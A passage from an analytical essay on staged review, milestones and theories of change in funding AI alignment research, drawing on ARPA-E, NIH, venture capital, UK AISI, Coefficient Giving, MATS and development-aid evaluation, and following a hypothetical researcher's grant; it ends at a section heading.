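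Howell thinks the first award works because it pays for a prototype, and probably not because of the prestige of winning. Santoleri and co-authors later found more direct support for this in a grant scheme covering many countries and industries, where companies that received a quality stamp without money did not improve their performance. For Petra, this means a foundation would help more by paying for her test than by offering an endorsement.

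The results suggest that staged money does the most good when it pays for a test that nobody else will fund and that will convince someone else to pay for the next stage. They don't show that second grants are generally wasteful. The estimate applies only to companies that still wanted the money and were near the funding cutoff, and fewer companies competed for second grants, so a moderate benefit would be harder to detect. Venture capitalists were also ready to take over funding the most promising companies. Timaeus similarly found larger funders, but if no other alignment funder wants to expand a project, a second grant may be the only way to use the first one's results.

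For an R61/R33 grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a researcher submits one application covering an exploratory phase (R61), a larger follow-on phase (R33) and the milestones for moving between them. Outside reviewers judge the whole plan at the start. When the first phase ends, NIH staff check the milestones and decide whether to fund the second, so a successful team doesn't have to write a new proposal and wait for another panel. But the applicant has to justify the second phase before the first has produced any results, and Petra would have to invent most of that justification.

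Meeting the milestones doesn't guarantee the money, either, because NIH also considers its budget and current priorities. ARPA-E avoids this problem by setting aside each project's full cost from the first year's budget, since Congress could eliminate its funding the following year. A foundation could promise the same security with a smaller reserve. If it ran ten tests like Petra's, each with an independent 10% chance of leading to a £600,000 project, reserving the full cost of all ten projects would take £6 million, but £1.2 million would cover every success 93% of the time.

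### How often investors check

Venture capitalists provide money in rounds, and a company that disappoints them may not get another. *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to study what determined how closely investors monitored them. Monitoring was more frequent in industries that spent more on research, had higher market values relative to their accounting value, and owned fewer physical assets. If a company with a factory fails, its investors can sell the building, but a half-finished idea is usually worth little to anyone else. When a company is still developing an idea, it is also harder for outsiders to tell whether the founders are making progress or continuing because they enjoy the work.

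Alignment research has nearly all of these features, which seems to argue for frequent reviews, but their effect depends on what the funder does with the information. An investor who checks often can still leave a company free to change its plans, whereas a grant that depends on a positive result every six months discourages exploration, as Manso's model predicts.

Venture contracts partly reflect this distinction. Kaplan and Stromberg (2002) found that contracts placed more conditions on entrepreneurs when risk inside the company was greater, such as when there were doubts about its management. When the business was more complex, contracts tied less of the entrepreneur's pay to performance. One plausible reason is that a simple target captures less of what matters in a complex business. For work like Petra's, this would favour regular conversations about the research and few binding targets.

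### Gates that rarely stop anything

Product developers often complain about reviews that never stop a project. The Engineer's *Idea to Launch Stage Gate Model* (2015) lists "projects that are never killed" among the common symptoms of poor governance, but gives no figures. Better evidence comes from ARPA-E's stopping rate of 6% or 11% and from GAO's finding that Department of Energy reviews rarely stopped a laboratory's exploratory project.

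A low stopping rate can be reasonable, because some projects fail only at the end and others improve when a manager changes them. But an agency that funds projects with low odds of success presumably expects most of them to fail, so a review that stops one project in ten is unlikely to save much of the money spent on failures.

One possible cause is that managers don't like to end projects they chose. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects changed programme director at least once, usually because directors serve short terms. The National Academies found no relationship between changing director and early termination, which counts somewhat against this explanation. However, projects that end early have less time to change directors, which could hide a greater willingness among new directors to stop projects.

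Cooper's remedy is what he calls gates with teeth, with named gatekeepers, written rules for how they decide, and success criteria that the team knows beforehand. At ARPA-E, US law goes further by requiring programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, as the National Academies note. Under either measure, people must still judge what counts as failure. A foundation could make stopping easier by asking the gatekeepers to choose between Petra's expansion and another use for the same £600,000, so that they could see what the foundation would give up by continuing.

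### Milestones that are too easy

A team that helps write its own milestones has a reason to choose ones it can meet. Suppose Petra's project has a 10% chance of success. If her milestone is to collect training records from two networks, nearly every competent team will meet it, so meeting it leaves her chance of success at about 10%. If the milestone is instead to find the same marks in both networks, and 80% of projects that will succeed and 20% of those that will fail would meet it, meeting it raises her chance to about 31%.

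There is little direct evidence on how common easy milestones are. At ARPA-E, only 9% of projects were green throughout, so the targets can't all have been trivial. As a partial remedy for easy milestones, the director may ask whether a milestone a team has met was ambitious enough and make later ones harder. But a team that expects success to bring harder targets may deliberately slow its progress.

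Renegotiation also makes it difficult to tell whether a team dropped a target because its experiments revealed a better approach or because it was going to miss the target. In the second case, the next green rating is misleading. The National Academies point out that ARPA-E would need a detailed record of why each milestone changed to work out how the changes affected the ratings. An alignment funder could start such a record by writing a sentence or two about each change.

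Another approach is to pay only after the team reaches a milestone. The advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2021) proposes this for nuclear technology, and argues that some conventional cost-sharing agreements between government and companies reward projects for taking longer. Payment on completion would remove that incentive, but it suits companies that can raise money in advance, not someone like Petra, who couldn't cover six months' rent while looking for growth rings she might not find.

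### Projects that suit the reviewers

DARPA's history shows how strict gates might change the kind of research an agency supports. According to *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018), Tony Tether made greater use of go/no-go deadlines after he became director in 2001, and projects ended if teams missed them. The share of DARPA's funding that went to university researchers fell by half, while total funding stayed constant. Tether was also moving the agency towards near-term military uses, so the deadlines may have caused only part of the fall. The deadlines suited that aim because a working prototype is easier to specify in advance than a discovery.

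Milestones about eventual use can cause a similar problem if they come too early. ARPA-E gives each team an adviser to help it plan how to bring its technology to market. Young university spinoffs found this useful, but companies with commercial experience said it added little. The National Academies warned that ARPA-E could burden early-stage projects with milestones about attracting investment before anyone knew whether the technology worked. They suggested making full market plans optional and asking teams to describe possible products if they could show that the technology was feasible. This is close to the rule Petra's foundation would use.

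Expert programme managers are probably the most promising remedy, because they can recognise valuable results that the milestones didn't cover. ARPA-E's directors all have research doctorates, and their short terms give them little reason to build a career on safe choices. But experts aren't always open to new ideas. In a randomised study cited by the National Academies, evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Knowing the subject might therefore make an expert manager too hard on Petra's grant.

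This kind of management also takes a lot of staff time. A director with 20 projects, roughly the number ARPA-E's directors expected to be able to support, has about 80 quarterly reviews a year. That may be reasonable for awards averaging $2.3 million, but a foundation that gave each £40,000 grant as much time would spend much of its exploration budget on salaries. It could instead pay an outside specialist for one day to review the result of Petra's first decisive test.

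## Staged review in alignment funding

Petra's foundation would ask little about impact for a £40,000 grant and much more for a £600,000 one. Real alignment funders follow this pattern only loosely. A British government programme asked every applicant about impact at the start, whatever the sum, while the field's largest foundation has approved some of its biggest grants within weeks.

### Two decisions before any research

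The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The first round had four steps:

1. Applicants sent an expression of interest by 10 September. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget.
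2. AISI's research sponsors, who are specialists assigned to support projects, judged each one on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable gave them a week.
3. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to write a full application with a sponsor's help.
4. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications. Each organisation contributing money could also apply its own criteria.

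UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them (about one in eight) and then funded 60 of those (about six in ten).

Applicants had to make a case for impact at the first stage, but sponsors helped them sharpen their theory of change only after shortlisting. UK AISI's *How to apply* lists "pathways for impact" under actionability, one of the five criteria applicants had to pass at the first decision, so Petra would have had to describe a pathway in her first 1,200 words. About 700 applicants were rejected at this stage, without help on their theory of change or individual feedback from AISI.

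The requirement for a pathway may have been less strict than it sounds, since a plan for sharing findings with the right people could count as one. Some winners are doing quite fundamental work. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They will test it at a meaningful scale, then examine whether its predictability helps people steer training towards safer models. Their case for impact is short and makes its most doubtful step easy to see. But without seeing the rejected applications, outsiders can't tell how many good ideas failed for lack of such a case.

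A bigger difference from staged review is that AISI made both decisions before paying for any research. Between September and October, it could learn how well applicants explained their ideas, but not much about whether the ideas worked. The two steps were worthwhile because they saved hundreds of people from writing a full application for nothing, but they gave AISI little of the option value that comes from paying for a first test.

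AISI didn't ask for a stronger case for impact from applicants requesting larger sums, either. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that the amount they requested wouldn't affect their chances if they justified it fully. Only the reporting after the award would be proportionate to a project's value and length. AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which offers £50,000 to £200,000, has the same two steps and also asks for "clear pathways to impact", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The nearest thing to Petra's second gate is a rule that grantees who need more money than AISI first agreed must send a rationale, a budget and an impact assessment, with no guarantee of getting the extra money.

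AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. If a team can't finish and has no valid reason, AISI may end the funding or ask for part of it back. These terms protect public money, but they make the wording of the original promise very important. If Petra tested for growth rings and found none, she would still have completed the project if she had promised only to run the test, but she might have to explain why she had failed if she had promised a tool for auditors.

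The amount of money available also affected who passed the second decision. New partners raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution would fund more projects that had already been reviewed, without changing how AISI chose them. At the average grant of about £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects instead of 60, so nearly half the winners may owe their grants to the new partners.

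### A second round that didn't open

In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the 60 awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* and said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grant schemes. It didn't give a reason there. Several of its alignment researchers had recently left to found Resolution, which may have left it short of sponsors, but that is a guess.

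The change of plan is a problem for grantees whose first project goes well. A review between stages is useful only if someone is ready to pay for the next stage, and a team can't count on a funding round that may not happen.

AISI's August account gave the number and total value of the grants but no research findings. It was too early to expect many, because AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months. Some teams may also have published results themselves. Each team has to send AISI a final report. If AISI published these reports, including the disappointing ones, outsiders could begin to judge its choices. The 41 shortlisted teams it rejected would make a good comparison group, since they passed the same first screen and had the same kind of help.

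### A 300-word start

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) reviewed applications in stages and planned closer review for larger grants. It offered about $40 million over five months, in grants of roughly $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Applicants invited to continue then sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. These and a short video call would probably be enough for a small grant, but staff wanted to discuss their main doubts about larger proposals. New organisations faced further checks and a higher bar.

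Applicants had little room for a theory of change in 300 words, but Open Philanthropy had already written much of it in its call, which set out 21 research areas and the dangers that made them important. ARPA-E's directors similarly argue for a programme before any team applies. Staff might still ask applicants to connect their project to those dangers. Petra would have been lucky that one area included theoretical work on how a model's internal structure develops during training. Her search for growth rings is more experimental, but close enough to justify writing 300 words.

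Open Philanthropy's call gave lower priority to proposals outside its list of topics. It also set a high bar for three of the listed topics, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. Applicants proposing a new approach had to explain how it would avoid or reduce scheming. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and reviewers can reasonably be wary of proposals they can't assess. Still, this is nearly the reverse of an exploration budget, because the applicants with the least evidence to offer had to meet the highest standard.

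The call is hard to judge from the foundation's published totals. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a single total for its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, without separating grants made through the call. Readers can't tell from that total how many applicants got past the first 300 words, or whether those who asked for more money were rejected more often.

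### A research plan before the extension

The training programme MATS pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks, then lets some continue in an extension. This is closer to true staged review, because participants do some research before the programme decides who continues.

*MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 15% of 429 applicants entered the main research phase. Mentors generally chose them through demanding questions and tasks. MATS had considered impact earlier, when it chose the mentors, by asking how much each mentor's agenda might reduce catastrophic risk and how much "exploration value" it had, including whether it could lead to a paradigm shift. A newcomer could therefore join an agenda that someone else had already made the case for.

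One mentor, Neel Nanda, added his own selection stage. He gave 30 people a month of remote training that ended with a short research project, and 10 of them progressed to the main phase. This stage tested whether people could do research, without requiring them to explain the research's eventual impact.

MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), written partway through the main phase, required two to five pages on the danger the project addressed, its theory of change, the ways it might fail and the work planned during and after the programme. MATS expected this to take five to eight hours. Markers gave up to 20 points for the account of the danger, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work. They checked whether the writer had stated the main assumptions and considered harmful uses. They also checked whether the planned work would produce enough information to judge the project's success,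 which is probably the most useful question for anyone deciding later whether to continue the project.

Applicants to the MATS extension that began in April 2024 needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Former participants and other contractors judged the plans. MATS admitted 36 of 50 applicants, according to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*. That summer, MATS told the next group that the mentor's assessment would remain the main test, though mentors would consider the plan. This order seems right, since a mentor has watched the person work for weeks and the plan is mostly a forecast.

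The programme has since grown. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, and MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 120 places. The extension is now funded and lasts 6 to 12 months. Participants still traditionally write a research plan, but MATS says the extension is open to those who show "strong research potential" and doesn't mention the plan as a condition.

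| Programme | Passed the first decision | Passed the second | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2025–26 | About 13% | 59% | About four weeks of work on the application |
| MATS, 2023–24 | 15% | 72% of those who applied | Ten weeks of research |
| MATS, 2026 | About 5% | Roughly 80% of those who applied, in recent groups | 10 to 12 weeks of research |

In each case, the stricter decision comes first, when the reviewers know least. If first impressions predict results as poorly as ARPA-E's review scores did, it might be better to admit more people for a shorter trial and then continue with fewer of them. But that would require more mentors. In a 2023–24 survey, 95% of MATS mentors said that one more participant would take time away from their own projects.

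Eighteen of the 36 people in the spring 2024 extension answered a survey about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work and three were unemployed. Because the other half didn't answer, the true share working full-time on AI safety could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. About three-quarters had published something, counting blog posts and code. The retrospective gives 57% in one place as the share of people with a peer-reviewed paper, and in another as the share of published work accepted by a conference, which would be only about 43% of everyone.

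One person co-founded a research organisation, Decode Research. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to do this and succeeded. MATS didn't report what happened to the 14 people it turned down, so these results can't show whether mentors and markers chose well. They suggest that a gate can select people who can produce research without ensuring that anyone will employ them afterwards.

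### Conditions on growth

Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, the organisation that grew partly out of Timaeus, is at the other end of the scale. Resolution announced in July 2026 that it would receive a base of $108 million and up to $52 million more, depending on both its success in hiring and its need for computing power. The grant was Coefficient Giving's largest ever for AI safety, and it was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

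The announced conditions concern growth, not research findings. They keep Coefficient Giving from paying for unfilled positions and unused computers. But if Resolution hires well and can use the computers, it could receive the whole $160 million even if its research produces nothing useful. The two parties may have agreed on private reviews as well. The announced conditions may also track research progress slightly, because a promising result would probably increase the need for computing power.

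Resolution hopes either to make progress towards more reliable alignment or to find out why alignment is hard. Making the second tranche depend on positive findings would discourage the latter. It would be better to base the decision on whether Resolution had run its most important tests well, as with Petra's renewal.

For now, later funders may have to provide the missing review point. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only initial funder, and Resolution hopes to attract others once it has shown that people working with AI systems can make progress on alignment theory and experiments.

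### Larger grants and faster approvals

The Resolution grant is part of a broader increase in Coefficient Giving's funding. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026, after committing $352 million in August alone, it expected to exceed $1 billion for the year. Most of the grants over $20 million that its global catastrophic risks teams have made date from 2026.

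A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigates it. If each has a 5% chance of missing a danger and they judge independently, both will miss it 1 time in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for a lone regrantor. But the second person hears about the project from the first, so their judgments are not fully independent and the protection is weaker than this estimate suggests.

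Coefficient Giving took only 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It calls this an initial grant, so it may make a proper decision about expansion later, but $10 million is a large sum for a first stage compared with Timaeus's first test, which cost $143,200.

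Other large grants went to organisations that Coefficient Giving already knew. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. That is more than double what Epoch AI had received from the foundation in the previous four years. These grants are a kind of staged review in which the funder judges an organisation by its earlier work instead of by formal milestones.

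Coefficient Giving's main reason for hurrying is that transformative AI may arrive within a few years. Making a decision in 12 days instead of roughly two months, the target in the 2025 call, would save about seven weeks. If the chance of having another year to use the results is 50% each year, those seven weeks are worth about 9% of the grant's expected benefit. If the chance is 90%, they are worth about 1.4%. On the shorter timeline, seven more weeks of investigation would have to make the grant about a tenth better to justify the delay, which is a large improvement to expect. On the longer one, asking a few good questions might improve the grant enough. Coefficient Giving is uncertain about timelines.

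This is an argument for making the first decision quickly. It is a much weaker argument against a later gate, as long as the funder keeps paying the team during the review.

Trust in a team is a stronger argument against gates. In the earlier two-stage example with a payoff of 80, a gate that passed 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones was worth having when the chance of success was 10%. As that chance rises, the gate saves less money on bad projects and stops more good ones by mistake. Above about 34%, a binding gate of that quality does more harm than good.

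Redwood may well be above that level for research like its past work. But a good record is weaker evidence of how an organisation will do at a new kind of work, or at the same work with several times the staff. Resolution's founders had good records when they applied, but their new organisation had none. Skilled people can also spend years on an agenda that doesn't work.

Coefficient Giving also says that staff time is its main constraint. This is a good reason to simplify small grants, but a poor reason to skip a research review of the largest ones. Suppose one grantmaker commits $25 million a year, or about $100,000 per working day. An extra day spent on a $50,000 grant delays $100,000 in other grants, twice the amount at stake. Ten extra days spent on the last $52 million for Resolution would delay $1 million, and would be worthwhile if they had even a 2% chance of preventing the $52 million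 from being wasted. This assumes that a dollar delayed is worth as much as a dollar saved, but the difference between the two cases is large enough that the conclusion would hold even if that assumption were off by a good deal.

Another reason is that Coefficient Giving expects new donors to enter the field and wants organisations to be ready to use their money well. Organisations need time to hire, and few people would leave a well-paid job at an AI company for a six-month trial. Large commitments can therefore attract researchers whom a cautious funder would not, but they also make it harder to stop funding an organisation. If Resolution hires dozens of people on one foundation's money, ending that funding would put most of them out of work, and the grantmakers who recommended it would know them all.

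It is therefore easiest to require a review before the next expansion, while keeping the existing team's funding safe. Coefficient Giving could have approved the $108 million just as quickly and asked three outside specialists to study the first year's findings before it released the final tranche. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid human researchers, two weeks' work by all three would cost $36,000, less than 0.1% of the $52 million.

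## Treating a theory of change as a hypothesis

Specialists who review the first year of a large grant need something to compare the findings with. Reviewers can check whether the grantee delivered any products it promised and, if the grantee and the funder wrote down the assumptions behind the work, which of those still hold. Evaluators of social programmes have recommended checking assumptions this way since at least the 1990s, and aid organisations have since tried it in many countries.

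### Testing the assumptions behind a programme

Carol Weiss's *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) discusses American programmes that tried to improve everything in a poor neighbourhood at once, from schools to housing. Evaluators mostly measured outcomes such as employment, which could show that a programme had fallen short but not why. Weiss wanted them to write out the theory behind a programme in detail, collect data on each step, and find where the theory broke down.

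Weiss's simplest example is job training for disadvantaged young people. She lists 15 assumptions, including that the young people hear about the course, attend regularly, find vacancies and stay in the job. If each assumption had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all 15 would hold only about 21% of the time. She reports that even the best job-training programmes raised participants' employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent. An evaluator who knows that trainees learned the skills but found no vacancies can suggest a better programme than one who knows only the employment rate.

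Weiss wanted to spend evaluation money on central assumptions still in doubt rather than test everything. Evaluators of programmes that help people stop smoking, for example, don't check again that stopping is good for health, because researchers have already established that. She also thought a programme might work by several routes, and that evaluators should abandon a route only when its effects had petered out.

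The American evaluator Michael Quinn Patton developed an approach he called developmental evaluation. The evaluator joins a team whose plans are still changing and supplies evidence for its decisions, instead of judging a settled design at the end. The team gets the evidence sooner, but an evaluator who helped choose a plan may find it harder to say that it has failed.

By 2012 the UK's aid department, DFID, was asking for theories of change in its own programmes. Vogel (2012) interviewed 40 people from 25 organisations for the department's *Review of the use of 'Theory of Change' in international development*. A DFID team in the Democratic Republic of Congo saw that earlier programmes had built roads without clear evidence that development followed. The team asked what else had to happen for roads to lead to development, and because it found gaps in its data, it included continuing research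 in the new programme.

Craig Valters studied how The Asia Foundation, a non-profit development organisation, used theories of change in four countries. In *Theories of Change* (2015), a later paper for the London think tank ODI, he described them as hypotheses and complained that many organisations write one at the start of a project and leave it "to sit gathering dust". He recommended keeping every old version. He also thought funders could hold programmes accountable for what they had learned and how they had adapted, which is close to the rule Petra and her foundation need.

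### A procedure, and Petra's four links

These ideas can be combined with the advance criteria of staged review in six steps:

1. Write the chain. Start from the next piece of work and keep asking what happens next until you reach the result the funder wants.
2. Mark the assumptions. One of Vogel's interviewees suggested writing each as a plain statement of something the team believes. Another sorted them into beliefs about cause and effect, about how well people will carry out the work, and about outside conditions.
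3. Estimate how likely each link is to hold.
4. For each doubtful link, choose an observation that would count against it.
5. Set a review date by which that observation should be available.
6. State in advance which results would lead to revision and which would end the project.

Suppose Petra's first test succeeded and she has asked for £600,000. She wants auditors to use the marks to tell when a model picked up a hidden goal.

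| Link | Confidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Large networks have the marks too | 0.9 | Most of the large networks she examines have none |
| The marks show when a network picked up a goal | 0.8 | She plants goals at known times, and the marks date them no better than guessing |
| The marks survive later training | 0.5 | They disappear after an ordinary round of further training |
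| Auditors make better judgements with the marks | 0.9 | Auditors who see them do no better than auditors who don't |

If the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.324. Petra should first test whether the marks survive. If they do, the figure doubles to 0.648, and if they don't, this chain fails and she has to replace it. She would learn much less by starting with large networks, because success there would raise the figure only to 0.36.

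A less reliable test would move the figure less. If it gave the right answer 80% of the time, a pass would raise the overall chance to 0.52 and a failure would lower it to 0.13. A test can also fail because the team ran it badly. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* explains Weiss's later distinction between the theory of how people carry out a programme and the theory of why it works. Petra should rule out a faulty experiment before giving up the assumption.

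The estimates are more useful for showing where people disagree than for producing the total of 0.324, which nobody should take literally. If an experienced auditor gives the last link 0.4 instead of 0.9, the total falls to 0.144, and Petra should talk to more auditors. Omitting a link amounts to giving it a probability of 1. Petra's chain ends with the auditors, but a company still has to act on what they find. If there is an even chance of that, the total falls from 0.324 to 0.162.

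Reviewers can also reach the wrong conclusion because of when the review takes place. Carnegie Endowment's *Improving Development Aid Design and Evaluation* (2015) gives the example of a foundation supporting gay rights groups in the United States. In 2006 same-sex marriage was legal only in Massachusetts, and 24 states had banned it or civil unions in their constitutions over the previous two years. Reviewers that year could easily have concluded that the strategy had failed, but the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015.

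An early review can also overstate a programme's success. Weiss describes a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego that policymakers hailed as a great success because about 6% more participants than controls had jobs after two years. By the fifth year, part of the difference had faded. A funder can reduce both errors by reviewing the link in the theory of change that should have produced evidence by then, and leaving the final outcome for later. For Petra, that might mean reviewing after three months whether the marks survive, but not yet whether AI has become safer.

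### Links that depend on one another

Multiplying the probabilities works if the links are independent, or if Petra estimates each one assuming the earlier links hold. Suppose she estimated each link separately, but two of them are related. It might be that only deep, clear marks survive, which are easy to date, or that the surviving marks are coarse and harder to date. The table shows the extreme cases, with all four separate estimates unchanged.

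| Relation between surviving and being datable | All four links hold, before the test | After the marks survive | Marks can be dated, if they fade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.324 | 0.648 | 0.8 |
| Marks that survive can always be dated | 0.405 | 0.81 | 0.6 |
| Marks that survive are as hard to date as possible | 0.243 | 0.486 | 1 |

Passing the test doubles Petra's chances in every row, however the links are related. The relation between the links does affect her initial chances and how much she can salvage after a failure. If the marks fade, she might propose using copies of the network saved during training to trace where a dangerous skill came from. That plan still requires her to date the marks. In the second row, the failure has cut her confidence that she can date them from 0.8 to 0.6, so the replacement chain is a quarter less likely to succeed than it would be if the links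 were independent.

A team that replaces a broken link in its theory should therefore re-estimate the links it keeps. Reusing the old numbers is tempting, especially when the team is rushing to prepare for a review.

### Foundations that plan to change course

Large American foundations have adopted parts of this procedure. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation calls its method outcome-focused philanthropy. Its staff define the outcomes they want and the signs of progress they expect, then formally reconsider each strategy after several years and decide whether to renew, change or end it. *Planning for Monitoring, Learning, and Evaluation at Small- to Medium-sized Foundations* recommends that smaller funders build evaluation around a strategy or hypothesis to be tested, and plan it early enough to collect baseline information.

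A review after several years suits a foundation that expects to exist for decades. An alignment funder with short timelines would need one much sooner, at least for the assumptions most likely to be wrong.

In "Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World" (2014), John Kania, Mark Kramer and Patty Russell, who had earlier helped to promote strategic philanthropy, argued that foundations could not predict how their grants would change complex social problems. They recommended emergent strategy, in which a foundation keeps its broad aim but adapts its plan as circumstances change. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, defended strategic philanthropy the following year, arguing that it had always left room for feedback and correction.

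Neither side wants a foundation to follow a plan that has stopped working, so they are closer than the titles suggest. They differ more over how much to predict. Kania and his colleagues are probably right that a foundation can't forecast the whole route to a safer world, but Petra can still predict whether marks will survive a round of training. Without at least small predictions like this, a funder will find it hard to notice that it was wrong.

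### Do organisations actually revise them?

The most detailed account of regular revision comes from The Asia Foundation. *Strategy Testing* (Ladner, 2015) describes how the foundation's teams stopped ordinary work for about a day every three or four months to go through a timeline of recent events and reconsider their theory of change. They then explained and justified each significant revision on a form, and a regional team checked the new logic. Ladner draws on four rounds of these reviews across 10 countries and 16 programme initiatives.

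Some teams made large changes. In Mongolia, staff had long mentored a new unit of city officials in Ulaanbaatar's informal settlements. The work built useful relationships, but a review showed that it wasn't leading to better urban services. In Bangladesh, a team helping the leather industry move to cleaner premises added training after learning that a new waste treatment plant would be of little use without people who could run it. A hydropower team in Nepal revised almost all its strategies at once.

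In its reviews, the Asia Foundation asks teams what has changed and whether the strategy should change too. It doesn't ask them what result they had said in advance would count against the strategy. Teams therefore give their reasons for a revision after the event, and a team that wanted to continue could usually find some.

*The Strategy Testing Workbook* (Nixon, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than a decade of the method at the same organisation and confirms that danger. Review sessions sometimes turned into updates for donors, or justified carrying on as before. Some teams held regular sessions without a solid theory of change to discuss, and others had one too complicated for them to understand. Weak theories produced what Nixon and colleagues call an "anything goes" version of the work. Several of the most successful teams depended on one sympathetic official at the donor,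 and could lose momentum when that person changed posts.

The Asia Foundation designed the method, ran the programmes and published both accounts, so its admissions of failure are more convincing than its claims of success. Neither account reports what share of reviews led to a substantial change, or compares the results with those of similar programmes without reviews.

Other cases are just as mixed. Valters reports that a UK-funded programme in Nigeria went through at least a dozen versions of its logframe, a table of planned activities and results. Staff on a later DFID programme in the Democratic Republic of Congo were allowed to change its activities as they learned, but pressure to show value for money encouraged them to spend on tasks they had already planned. At the Dutch organisation Hivos, staff rethought some assumptions, but donors' demands limited how far they could act on their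 new thinking.

Evaluators haven't always tested the theories either. In *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) examined six published evaluations that claimed to test a programme's theory, and found that the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to it. At least one evaluation identified unnecessary parts of a programme, which a funder could cut to save money. On this evidence, organisations can make important revisions to their theories of change, but scheduling a review doesn't ensure that they will.

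### A form to fill in

Many practitioners fear that a theory of change will become paperwork. Vogel's interviewees felt strongly that this would happen if funders made it compulsory. Green (2014), in *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used*, asked whether theories of change would become a box-ticking exercise, as he thought the logframe had in aid agencies. *Theories of Change in International Development* (Valters, 2014) provides evidence that this was already happening, since some of The Asia Foundation's theories described donors' interests better than conditions on the ground.

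The main cause is that the reader of the document also controls the money. An applicant who gives a link a probability of 0.5 may lose to one who gives the same link 0.9. A funder can weaken this incentive to overstate confidence by paying for the test of a doubtful link whatever the result, and by asking for the full chain only when an applicant wants to expand a project.

Privacy may also help. *Six Key Findings on the Use of Theories of Change* (Valters, 2014) quotes a member of The Asia Foundation's Philippines staff who found the exercise useful "because we never have to publish it". But if the document is wholly private, nobody outside the project can object to it. Petra could keep her working notes to herself and give the foundation a dated copy of the chain at the start and at each revision.

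Toomey, Marder and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental in research. In *Rethinking the language of research impact* (2026), they argue that a social programme begins with a proposed solution and research begins with a question, so a researcher can't plan impact as if it were a product. They cite interviews with 40 British academics whose work had scored highly for impact, none of whom described a straight path from results to users. The interviews are good evidence against requiring a straight path, though they can't show whether planning would have helped or hindered these people. Toomey and colleagues recommend that researchers navigate towards impact and change course as they learn.

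Petra's procedure is compatible with most of this, since under it she expects her route to change and tests only the next few steps. For a mathematician whose work may have no use for ten years, even those steps might be mostly guesswork, and a protected exploration budget would be a better way to fund the work.

### A theory that can never fail

If Petra may revise her theory whenever a link breaks, she might never have to admit that it is wrong. Weiss saw part of this problem when she warned that theories of change can be too loose to test, and that evaluators would struggle to know when to reject one unless its supporters had said what they were not assuming. Timaeus's change from fast "phase transitions" to "developmental stages" was hard to judge for this reason.

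Repeated revision also gives bad ideas more chances to pass by luck. If a false assumption has a 20% chance of passing each test, a project allowed to try three theories, all of them false, has a 49% chance of passing at least once. With five theories, the chance is 67%. To keep it at 20% over three attempts, the foundation would need tests that false assumptions pass only about 7% of the time. It should therefore demand stronger evidence for a second or third theory than for the first.

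The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought a change to a theory was progress if it made new predictions and some of them came true. If the change only explained away the latest failure, he considered the research programme to be degenerating. By this standard, Petra can't rescue her project by saying that the marks survive "in a weaker sense". Tracing a skill through saved copies would be a better revision, because she can test it on data she hasn't examined yet.

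The foundation can write these limits into the grant. For example, if the marks fade, Petra may propose one replacement theory within a month, with a new test that costs no more than £30,000. If that fails too, the project ends and she receives the promised three months' living costs. Someone other than Petra should decide whether the test failed. The Asia Foundation invites an informed outsider, whom it calls a critical friend, to ask hard questions at reviews, but Nixon and colleagues say that managers often struggle to get such questions asked even then. An outsider who applies a criterion agreed months earlier has an easier job and doesn't have to persuade the team that its idea was bad.

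## How alignment groups have revised their theories of change

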